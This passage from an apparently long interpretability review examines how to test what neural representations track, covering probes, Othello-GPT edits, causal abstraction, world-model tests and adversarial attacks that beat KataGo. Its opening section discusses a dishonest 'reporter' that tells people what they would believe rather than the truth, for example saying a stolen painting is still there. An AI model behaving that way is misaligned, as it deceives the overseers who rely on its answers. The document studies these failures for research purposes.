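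The counterexample is a reporter that learns to predict what a person would believe after watching the footage. In every scene that people understand correctly, it gives the same answers as an honest reporter. If a thief takes the painting and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, an honest reporter would answer that the painting is gone, but this one would answer that it is still there. Both reporters fit the training data equally well, so the training is underspecified in D'Amour and colleagues' sense.

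Mistakes in the human answers make this problem worse. If people are fooled in one of every 100 training scenes, an honest reporter will match their answers 99% of the time, while one that perfectly predicts their beliefs will match every time. Training would then favour the dishonest reporter, and more data of the same kind would only favour it more strongly.

Favouring simpler reporters is a natural remedy, since predicting human beliefs sounds complicated, but it could select the wrong reporter. The model may represent the world in a way that is very hard to translate into human terms, while a person's judgement of a video may be fairly easy to predict. The simpler reporter would then be the one that predicts human beliefs.

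Experiments have made more progress where researchers know the truth. Sobotka and colleagues could train their probes on the real hidden cards and strategies, so the probes had no human mistakes to copy. Their results show that a simple reporter can be more accurate than a model's own statements, and the language models in *Causal Tongue-Tie* showed a similar gap. But these experiments don't address the difficulty that Christiano and colleagues describe. In a closer test, researchers would train a reporter only on questions that people answer correctly, then evaluate it on questions that people get wrong but whose answers the researchers know.

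Sobotka and colleagues note that other researchers have searched, without using labels, for a direction in internal states that behaves like truth. That removes the incentive to copy human mistakes, but the search still needs a way to recognise truth. Consistency is not enough, for example, because a person's false beliefs can be consistent too. Sobotka and colleagues also found that a model's stated beliefs were generally easier to read from its internal state than the true values. An internal state can therefore contain several candidates for what the model "believes", and the one that is easiest to read may not be the most accurate.

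### Readable information that plays no part

A probe may also find information that the system never uses. Su and Zhang's two-number example shows that this is possible in principle, and the networks that scored 0% on two-part images may be a real case. A new last layer could read the bottom half, but there is little evidence that the original decisions depended on it. The objection is weaker for Waterbirds, because the original classifiers recognised birds on grey backgrounds and the bird contributed to their scores on ordinary images.

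Sobotka and colleagues reply that their definition of a belief doesn't assume that the model uses it. Each component of a language model begins by applying a linear operation to the internal state, so information that a linear probe can read is also available to the model's next step. If the model doesn't act on that information, they count this as the failure they are trying to measure. Their answer is reasonable if the question is whether the model could have played better, but it doesn't show that the model had predicted what its opponent would do and then not used the prediction.

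One result from Sobotka and colleagues suggests that the models sometimes choose actions without relying on an internal belief about the opponent's type. When the possible types differed in their payoffs, probes identified the type least accurately, yet Llama chose the best action 94% of the time. They suggest that Llama may have acted directly on the past moves and payoffs, without representing the type at all. If so, a poor internal belief about the type would be weak evidence of how well the model could play.

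Changing the internal state gives more direct evidence. Sobotka and colleagues pushed the model's internal state in the direction their probe associated with a different opponent's strategy, then compared the model's actions with those it chose when the opponent really played that way. In the A-or-B games, the push brought the actions closer to this target about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The payoffs varied at random, so a push that merely made the letter A more likely should have helped in only about half the games. This is evidence that the models made some use of the information. In poker, the effect for gpt-oss was close to chance.

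The weak effect could mean that the models made little use of an accurate belief, or that the probe found only part of what they used. Researchers could try to separate these explanations by looking for a change to the internal state that reliably makes a model act as if it faced a different opponent. In the example where B always pays 5, lowering the believed probability that the opponent plays A from 0.7 to 0.3 should move the model from A to B. If A instead paid 2 against A and 8 against B, the same change should move it from B to A. If a change did both, and random changes of the same size did not, that would be strong evidence that the model's decisions depend on a belief about its opponent.

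## How to tell what a representation tracks

The four views differ on what counts as evidence that a representation has captured the cause of an outcome, and on whether broader training or stronger optimisation makes a representation more likely to capture it. They also differ on whether a system can rely on what it observes now, without tracking the rest of the situation, when some of its choices become binding before later information arrives.

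Different tests of similar systems can suggest opposite conclusions about what their representations track. The Othello model discussed earlier encodes the board and uses it to predict moves, but other researchers have found that similar models make little use of the board when they learn new tasks. These findings are compatible because the tests measure different things.

### Probes and their controls

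Probes are the weakest test but the easiest to run, because they need only a system's internal states and correct labels. Their main weakness is that a probe can learn the task itself. If an internal state preserves everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can compute almost anything from it.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the output of ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict those labels. Because the labels are random, a probe has to memorise which one belongs to which word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the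 real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are equally good at parts of speech, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also learn meaningless labels, so its accuracy on real labels is weaker evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have its small accuracy advantage because it makes the word easier to identify.

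A probe can have low selectivity and still be reading information from the representation rather than learning the task itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the model. It reached 74.48% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison and contradicted the paper's other results. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot contain information about random labels. A representation that identifies each word does contain what a probe needs to look up the word's label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly one can describe the labels using the representation, and includes the probe's complexity in the description length.

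A worse problem for questions about causes is that selectivity can be high even when a system encodes only a correlate of the property being probed. In the hospital example, a probe for exposure is right 86% of the time even if the system encodes only the stamp. If researchers give each patient a random label instead, the probe is right only about 50% of the time, because the stamp does not identify the patient. Selectivity is the difference, 36 points, which is higher than for any probe in the table. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property itself, which would be the wrong conclusion here.

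A better control would target the suspected correlate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether inserting a given internal state would help a language model reach the right answer. Early states in a chain of reasoning helped more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting a state's position. The paper therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes in its main analysis beat their controls. In the hospital, researchers could test the probe separately on stamped and unstamped files. If the representation tracked only the stamp, the probe would have to give the same answer for every file in each set.

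### Editing the board inside Othello-GPT

Even a well-controlled probe cannot show whether a system uses the information the probe detects. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Emergent World Representations* by changing the internal state of the Othello model, Othello-GPT.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of the discs as well as on which squares are empty.

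Li and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 or E3, and the model learned to predict the next square without ever seeing a board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained model. The researchers also trained a version on data that excluded games opening with C5, about a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02%, so memorising games cannot explain the result.

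They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong. A probe with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, or about one square per board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a nonlinear probe might have computed the board itself. The same kind of probe got about 26% of squares wrong on an untrained network, which also retains information about the moves. This is some evidence that the probe didn't compute the board itself, but training might have put the moves into a form that made the board easier to compute.

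The editing experiment gives better evidence. Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the model's internal state in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. They repeated this in each of the later layers, because those layers partly undid the change. Changing a disc changes which moves are legal, so if the model relies on the board it encodes, its predictions should fit the altered board even though the moves it received are the same.

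Li and colleagues tested whether the edited model predicted the legal moves on the altered board in 1,000 positions. If the altered board had ten legal moves, they compared these with the model's ten most likely moves and counted every mismatch. The edited model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the unedited model. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could have produced the altered board, and the averages were 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it. Such boards never appeared in the model's training, so it could not have memorised which moves were legal on them. The researchers had also trained the probe only to read boards, so its training could not have fitted the edits to the moves they produced.

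Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the same model records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were about 99.6% accurate at the best layer, compared with 75% for linear probes for black, white and empty. The reason resembles the earlier XOR example. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's, and a linear probe cannot combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is. So when a probe fails, the model may still represent the information in other terms.

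Nanda and colleagues could edit the model's representation of the board by adding a single vector to the internal state at each layer. The edited model averaged 0.10 errors when they flipped a disc and 0.02 when they erased one. They found that this representation does not explain everything the model does. In the second half of the game, the model had often computed the legal moves before the layer where their probe could first read the whole board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and a larger share of those are legal moves. Editing the board representation still worked in these positions, with an average of 0.112 errors.

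If editing a feature changes the output, that feature can influence the output, but other features may influence it too. If the output stays the same, the test is also inconclusive, because the system may store the same information elsewhere. The subtitle of *Refit the Probe* (2026), "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test", makes a similar point about removing a feature.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy without using labels. They consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier studies provided. Their result shows that more than one model encodes the board, but the edits remain the best evidence that a model uses this encoding.

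### Matching a network to an algorithm

Editing a disc tests a single variable, and causal abstraction extends the idea to a complete hypothesis about how a network reaches its answers. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks from earlier definitions by Beckers and Halpern. Researchers write down an algorithm, match each of its variables to part of the network's internal state, and test whether changing that part has the effect the algorithm predicts.

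One standard task gives a network two pairs of items. The correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. Suppose the network receives A, A and B, C. Only the first pair matches, so it answers "no". Researchers then run it on D, E and F, F, where the first pair does not match. They copy the part of the internal state that supposedly represents whether the first pair matches from this run into the run on A, A and B, C. According to the algorithm, neither pair now matches, so the answer should change to "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

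A variable may be spread over many units, so Geiger and colleagues first transform the internal state with a reversible function, called an alignment map. They swap some of the resulting numbers and then reverse the transformation. They train the map so that the network follows the algorithm as closely as possible after swaps. They used only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear ones.

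Sutter and colleagues proved that the method becomes uninformative if the map can be any reversible function. Under their assumptions, such a map can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. They assume that every layer gives different inputs different internal states and that, for each possible output, every layer has some internal state that would lead to it. They also assume technical conditions on the inputs and the order of the steps.

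An unrestricted map can make a network appear to follow an algorithm that it doesn't follow. Suppose a network copies all four items from layer to layer and computes the answer in one final step, so no part of it represents whether the first pair matches. The map can compare the first two items and record the result as a new number. When researchers change that number, the reversed map can produce the internal state for a first pair that does not match. The network then gives the answer the algorithm predicts, although the map made the comparison.

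The theorem applies when a representation contains the relevant information and researchers want to know whether the network uses it, which is the question causal abstraction is meant to answer. It does not cover a representation that encodes two different situations identically. If a system encodes only the stamp, for example, no map can recover exposure.

Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such maps. With a complex enough map, a small network with random weights followed the algorithm for the pairs task in more than 80% of swaps. They also tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm for this task identifies the order of the names, then picks one. Complex maps matched models to this algorithm perfectly even when the models had random weights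 and could not do the task. The largest model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a complex map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training.

These maps worked on new examples like those in their training data, so ordinary held-out data did not reveal their flaw. They failed on sentences with names that were not in that training data. Testing a map on new names or impossible boards is therefore much more informative than testing it on more examples of the same kind.

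Restricting maps to linear ones also helps. In Sutter and colleagues' language-model experiment, linear maps matched the algorithm well only once the model could do the task. But Sutter and colleagues could not justify the restriction in principle, and linear maps sometimes matched the algorithm more accurately than the model performed the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some kinds of linear map can find false pathways, including one in which the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper recommends checking whether each apparent pathway is false. It does not recommend using only the simplest maps, because pure rotations failed to find meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexible maps.

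*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even if a network and an algorithm agree under all the corresponding interventions, this may not show where the network represents each variable. To show where, researchers must assign each variable a separate part of the network's internal state.

### Different routes to the same place

Behavioural tests examine only what a system does, so they avoid having to choose a map. Moving the coin in CoinRun was one such test. In small games, researchers can also measure an agent's regret with an exact solver, or its exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent could gain against it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces tests of whether a model that predicts sequences behaves as though it tracks the state those sequences lead to.

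Checking whether a model's next prediction is legal is a poor test of what its representation tracks. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each of which can hold 1,000. Any column that isn't full is a legal choice. A model that picks columns at random tracks nothing, but it can make an illegal move only when some column is full. If each column is equally likely to contain any number of discs from 0 to 1,000, no column is full on (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of boards.

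The tests use longer continuations. If two sequences lead to the same state, exactly the same continuations should be possible after both, and a model passes the compression test if it allows the same continuations after each. If the sequences lead to different states, some continuation must be possible after one and not the other. The distinction test measures the share of these differences that the model reproduces (recall) and the share of the model's differences that are real.

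Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to models trained on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks. They then tested the models with detours, sometimes replacing a model's chosen direction with another legal one that still left the destination reachable.

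| Measure | Shortest routes | Varied shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next direction legal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe identifies the intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction (recall) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour at each step | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8% | 3% | 100% |
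| Valid routes, 75% chance | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The first row is rounded, since no model was perfect. The shortest-route model found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips, but adding a small chance of detours ruined almost a third of its routes. Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's directions, and got streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. They then drew a map from correct routes with random mistakes added at the model's error rate. This map was much closer to the real one, so the number of mistakes alone did not explain the strange map. They concluded that models can do impressive things with an incoherent picture of the world, but that the incoherence makes them fragile on slightly different tasks.

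Some of the low scores are weaker evidence of a faulty map than they appear. The distinction test counts every legal route, however long, as a possible continuation. A model with a perfect map that considered only shortest routes would reject most of these, so it would tend to have low recall. Detours are also a large change for a model trained only on efficient trips. Neither explanation applies to the random-walk model, which had excellent distinction scores and handled detours well. It still failed half of the compression tests, which is better evidence that its map was incomplete.

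At least some of the failures may occur because the model loses track of its position on an otherwise usable map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) finds that the compression test produces rides far from those in the training data, where the model's internal record of its position becomes weak. Models recovered when researchers edited the position. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeats the Manhattan tests with different training objectives and reports a compression score of 0.71 for its best model, so low scores are not inevitable for this kind of network.

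The tests also separated two versions of Othello-GPT that older tests had rated as similar. The version that Li and colleagues trained on random games did well on both compression and distinction, and played almost perfectly after forced detours. The version they trained on championship games did badly on both and failed immediately after detours. The evidence from Othello depends partly on which games a model was trained on.

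Vafa and colleagues found the same gap between performance and structure in language models available in 2024. They gave the models clues about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, so its compression score was only 0.21.

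### New tasks for a model of orbits

A model might behave coherently on its original task but have learned something that does not carry over to other tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training models further on small new tasks. They argue that a model that has learned the structure behind its data should generalise from a few examples in ways that fit that structure.

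Vafa and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter model on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits accurately, by treating each as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether their model had learned something like Newton's law.

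In one test, Vafa and colleagues gave their model the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits of the planets in our solar system and trained it to predict the rest. Its predictions were poor. They then trained it to predict the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Across five samples of systems, they found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is one of the masses, so distance had no effect. A comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time. The researchers concluded that their model behaves as if it uses a different law for each sample instead of one universal law.

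The strange formulas are weaker evidence than they seem, because even a model that had learned Newton's law could not have worked out the size of the force from the positions. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, which varied by a factor of 10,000 in these simulations. But a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so it can hardly be inferred from the positions. The comparison system was given the masses, so it could work out the force.

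Other results in the paper avoid this problem. For our solar system, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces along each orbit so that the largest was 1, which removes the effect of mass, and the model's predictions were still poor. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses do affect the motion. The formula that best fit its answers was *m*₁/e<sup>*r*</sup>, where *r* is the distance. This formula makes the force weaker at greater distances, but it is still far from Newton's law.

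*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) raises a different objection, that the extra training may have damaged the representation it was supposed to test. It reports that after a model of the same size was retrained on the force task, a correlation describing the order in its internal geometry fell from 0.94 to −0.03. It recommends leaving the model unchanged and using a simple probe. If the objection is right, the original representation may have captured more physics than the retrained model's answers suggest. Vafa and colleagues' result would still matter to anyone planning to adapt the model in the same way, because structure lost during retraining does not help with the new task.

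*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) offers a reason for the original failure. Its models formed a force-based representation when given only a short stretch of the recent past, and one closer to Kepler's when given a long history. This makes sense because a model can fit an ellipse to a long history and follow it, but with only the last few positions it has to compute how the motion is changing.

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello models. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the models on 100 examples at a time. A model that generalises in terms of the board should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer (the same type of network as Othello-GPT) scored 0.703 with earlier training on Othello and 0.708 without it. Earlier training improved the scores of four other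 types of network, but all stayed well below 1.

This is consistent with the editing experiments. A model that encodes both the board and the order of the moves has two ways to fit the random labels, and 100 examples may not lead it to use the board. Its score can be low even if a probe could recover the state of every square. The test shows which information the model tends to use when it learns something new, whereas the edits show which information it uses to predict moves.

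When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the board, it often got some discs wrong but all the legal moves right. The models also gave more similar answers for two different boards if both had the same legal moves. This fits the view that a representation keeps what its objective rewards, since predicting legal moves never requires a model to distinguish such boards at that point in the game. But Nanda and colleagues' probes show that a model can still encode almost the whole board. The objective may therefore affect which differences a model relies on, even when the model still encodes the others.

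Models that scored higher for relying on the board also did better when Vafa and colleagues trained them on new questions about it, such as which player had more discs.

### The tests compared

| Test | Question it answers | Known way to be misled |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Can a reader of this kind recover the feature from the internal state? | The probe may compute the feature itself or detect a correlate. It may also miss a feature that the system stores under another description. |
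| Probe with random control labels | Does the probe do better than it does on labels it must memorise? | A correlate can produce high selectivity. A representation that identifies each input can produce low selectivity. |
| Editing the internal state | Does changing the encoded feature change the output as expected? | The system may have other routes to the same output or a second copy of the feature. |
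| Causal abstraction | Do swaps of internal states have the effects that a proposed algorithm predicts? | A flexible map can do the computation itself, even for a network with random weights. |
| Different sequences, same state | Does the system allow the same continuations whenever the state is the same? | The system may lose track of its position in unfamiliar sequences even if its map is sound. |
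| Forced detours | Does the system still succeed after moves it would not have chosen? | Failure may reflect unfamiliar situations, and success covers only the detours tested. |
| Further training on small tasks | Does the system generalise to new tasks in terms of the proposed structure? | Retraining can damage the representation, and the task may need information that the inputs do not contain. |

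## Whether broader training and stronger optimisation correct the representation

All three of Vafa and colleagues' Manhattan models nearly always chose legal directions, but the one trained on random walks had a much better map than the two trained on efficient routes. The models' scores were almost the same, but their training data differed in variety. Further training can add this variety. It can also optimise the same score harder, through longer training, a larger network or a deeper search, which can have the opposite effect on a representation.

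In the hospital example, a system scored on accuracy at the first hospital does best by following the stamp, so stronger optimisation only makes it follow the stamp more consistently. If the training files instead come equally from both hospitals, and nothing in them shows which hospital they came from, the stamp is right on 72.5% of files and exposure on 90%, and the most accurate rule follows exposure every time. Adding more files from only the first hospital would never have this effect. Similarly, CoinRun agents pursued the coin far more reliably when a few of their training levels had the coin in a different place.

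### Many tasks that share hidden causes

*Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2025) examines when training on many tasks leads a network to represent the hidden variables behind its inputs. In the simplest version, each trial has a hidden point on a square. The network receives 20 noisy readings of the point's two coordinates, scrambled by a fixed random network. Each task is to decide which side of a particular line the point is on. The network does all the tasks at once and gives a probability for each answer.

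An observer can work out from a correct probability how far the point is from the line. Suppose the average of the readings has a standard error of 0.05 and there is no other information about the point. If the average is 0.05 beyond the line, the probability that the point is on that side is about 84%. If it is 0.10 beyond, the probability is about 98%. The distances from two lines that cross are enough to locate the point.

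The paper's theorem extends this to any number of hidden variables. A network that gives the right probabilities must contain the best estimate of every variable in its internal state, provided that the readings are noisy, there are at least as many tasks as variables, and the tasks' boundaries cover every direction. Adding tasks does not help if they all test the same thing. A hundred parallel lines would reveal the point's position across the lines but not along them. Likewise, any number of tasks about *a* in the earlier two-bit example would leave out *b*.

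The noise matters because, without it, a perfect network would output 100% whether the point was just over the line or far beyond it. It would need to represent only which side of the line the point was on, which takes less information than a probability, as in Sevetlidis's experiments. These networks also compute each probability from a weighted sum of their internal values, so the theorem implies that a linear probe can recover the estimate, at least approximately. The theorems on causal models do not show how an agent stores its knowledge.

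To test this, Vafidis and colleagues froze trained recurrent networks and fitted a linear probe for the hidden point using three quarters of the square. In the remaining quarter, the probe explained 96% of the variation in the point's position, compared with 97% for a probe fitted on the whole square. The networks had been trained on all four quarters, so the result shows that their representation was orderly, but not that they could handle a region they weren't trained on.

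Probes did badly when there were fewer tasks than hidden variables. They did almost perfectly on transformers once there were as many tasks as variables, while recurrent networks often needed more tasks. Adding noise during training also improved the representation, even though the noisier networks had lower training accuracy, in the low 90s. Networks trained on three tasks with extra noise could match those trained on twelve with less.

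These experiments contained no shortcut, because every answer depended only on the hidden point. They show that varied tasks can make a network represent all the variables that matter, but they don't show that it would represent a cause rather than a correlate that predicted every answer equally well.

### How far ahead a network has to predict

Prediction can also supply variety, since each future observation is a separate target. In *Predictive learning as a network mechanism for extracting low-dimensional latent space representations*, Recanatesi, Farrell and colleagues (2021) trained a network on a card game with 25 hidden states on a two-dimensional grid. Each state had its own set of five random cards, so the cards did not show which states were neighbours. The network received the current cards and a move, and learned to predict the next cards. It could have memorised all 125 combinations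 of state and move, but its hidden layer arranged the states in a grid.

The same paper describes an agent exploring a square room. Individual units in a network became sensitive to the agent's location when the network predicted the agent's next observation, but apparently not when it only had to reproduce the current one.

In *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, Ratzon and Barak (2025) investigated why prediction sometimes fails to produce such a map. Their simplest environment is a corridor of numbered positions. The network receives a position and a move, such as "three to the right", and has to output the position where the move ends. Each position and each move has its own arbitrary code, so the codes do not show that position 7 is next to position 8. The prediction horizon is the longest move in the training data.

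The network's last hidden layer arranged the positions in a line when the horizon was long and the network had enough layers, but had no clear order when the horizon was short. The horizon needed grew in proportion to the length of the corridor. This may explain why single steps were enough in the card game, where one step crosses a substantial part of a small grid.

A network that has learned the order of the corridor can handle both short and long moves, so the ordered solution works whatever the move length. Ratzon and Barak use two effects to explain which solution the network learns. Training a deep linear network favours solutions that use few independent directions in its internal state, and longer moves make such solutions more useful. For a circular corridor with 100 positions, their approximate formula puts the effective number of directions in the best linear predictor at about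 32 when moves cover at most one position and about 4 when they cover up to ten. In the straight corridor, the leading direction adds the move to the starting position, which is the rule that generated the data.

Longer horizons also mean more training examples. In a corridor of 30 positions, there are 88 valid combinations of position and move if moves cover at most one position, and 690 if they cover up to 15. Memorising 690 answers is harder, but the rule for adding a move to a position stays the same. Ratzon and Barak suggest that this growing difference in complexity between memorising the answers and learning the rule is the general reason long horizons help, but they proved only parts of the argument, and only for simplified cases.

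In one experiment, Ratzon and Barak trained 290 networks on a 30-position corridor, with every horizon from 1 to 29. All of them reached 100% accuracy, but the short-horizon networks had disordered representations. The representations became more ordered as the horizon increased to about half the corridor's length, then started to use more dimensions again at longer horizons. Ratzon and Barak found a similar optimum in several settings but do not explain it.

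They found the same pattern with pictures. Networks received an image of a digit and a number to add, and had to draw the digit for the sum. Those trained with longer horizons did better on combinations withheld from training, and the correct sum was easier to read from their internal states. Here too, a longer horizon gave the networks more combinations to learn from.

### Causal models learned from text

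A network can learn the simple effect of moving along a corridor without separating causes from correlates. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, tested causal knowledge more directly. They created every four-variable causal model in which each variable is the sum of a constant, the weighted values of earlier variables and random noise, and each constant and weight is −1, 0 or 1. A model has four constants and six weights, so there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, models.

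Butkus and Kriegeskorte then wrote strings of symbols about these models and trained a transformer to predict the next symbol. Some strings contained a model's name, up to two interventions and the resulting values. Others contained a counterfactual question about a model and the correct answer. For 1,000 of the models, the training data included only the first kind of string.

The transformer could still answer counterfactual questions about those 1,000 models. Its average error in the predicted mean was 0.016, close to the 0.017 for models whose counterfactual answers had appeared in training. Giving the same average answer every time produced an error of 2.237. The transformer had evidently learned a general method for answering such questions and could apply it when data was its only information about a model.

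Linear probes recovered some parts of the causal models from the transformer's internal state much better than others. They identified the first variable's constant almost perfectly, but were right about the fourth variable's constant at most 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The transformer's answers were far too accurate for it to lack this information, so it probably stored the constant in another form or elsewhere.

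Butkus and Kriegeskorte also edited the transformer's internal state so that a probe indicated a causal link between the first two variables where there had been none. The transformer's answers changed to those that would be correct if the link existed. This is the same kind of evidence as the edits to Othello-GPT, but it comes from one worked example. The edit was also at an early layer, where probes identified that link in only 40% of new models.

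The experiment refutes the claim that a network trained only to predict can never learn more than correlations. But the transformer had two advantages that the hospital system lacks. First, its training text described interventions, in about 3,000 strings in total for each model. Second, the variables were numbered so that causes always came before effects, so the transformer never had to work out the direction of a causal link. The hospital data don't settle that direction. Butkus and Kriegeskorte point out that ordinary language also describes interventions and their results, so a language model may have the first advantage, at least for the causes that people write about.

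### A superhuman program that loses to beginners' opponents

Go is a good test of whether optimising one score hard enough can make up for a lack of variety. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. The strongest programs learn by self-play, in which a program plays against itself and training rewards winning. In theory, ideal self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

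*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's network suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning from each position, and a search uses these estimates to look ahead. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits.

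Researchers trained an adversary program in games against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. Their first adversary beat KataGo, when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early. A simple rule against early passing stopped this completely, so they trained another adversary against the version with the rule. The new adversary learned to capture a large ring of KataGo's stones.

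| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

The last two figures come from 50 games each. Deeper search helps but is not a practical remedy, because ten million visits would take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and the adversary loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time.

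KataGo's results against ordinary opponents did not reveal this weakness. The adversary's win rate is a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, which an average over normal games does not measure.

### What the network misjudges about a ring

The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the typical attack, in which the adversary forms a small group and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but does not take them. For most of the game, its network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

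KataGo's developer proposed that its convolutional network had learned a local procedure for judging whether a group is safe, and that this procedure fails on larger groups. For example, a procedure that moved from stone to stone, adding up signs of safety, could go round a ring of stones and count the same signs twice, which would explain why the network overestimates the ring's safety.

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the mistake by comparing the network's activity on a position containing a ring with its activity on one in which a single changed stone broke the ring. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly in layer 26. They then compared the original network with one later trained to resist the attack, and many of the differences on the ring position were in the same channels.

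*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes the best Go programs as failing to represent cyclic shapes. Taken literally, this may be too strong, because the activity in layer 26 changes when the ring is broken, so the network represents the two positions differently. It may represent that the ring is closed but not that it is in danger. Researchers could test this by training a probe on some ring shapes to predict whether the ring will survive, then testing it on other shapes. If the probe succeeded, the fault would lie in how the network uses the information.

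### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions with a ring attack in progress. The original adversary soon won almost no games. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against a network trained on these games, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. In the second defence, an adversary and a KataGo network took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In each of its turns, the network played 18% of its games against the latest adversary. The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained it from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it plays at the level of top human professionals at 32,768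 visits.

| Defence | Search per move | Games won by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play, network of December 2023 | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| Ring positions in self-play, network of May 2024 | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 visits | 81% |
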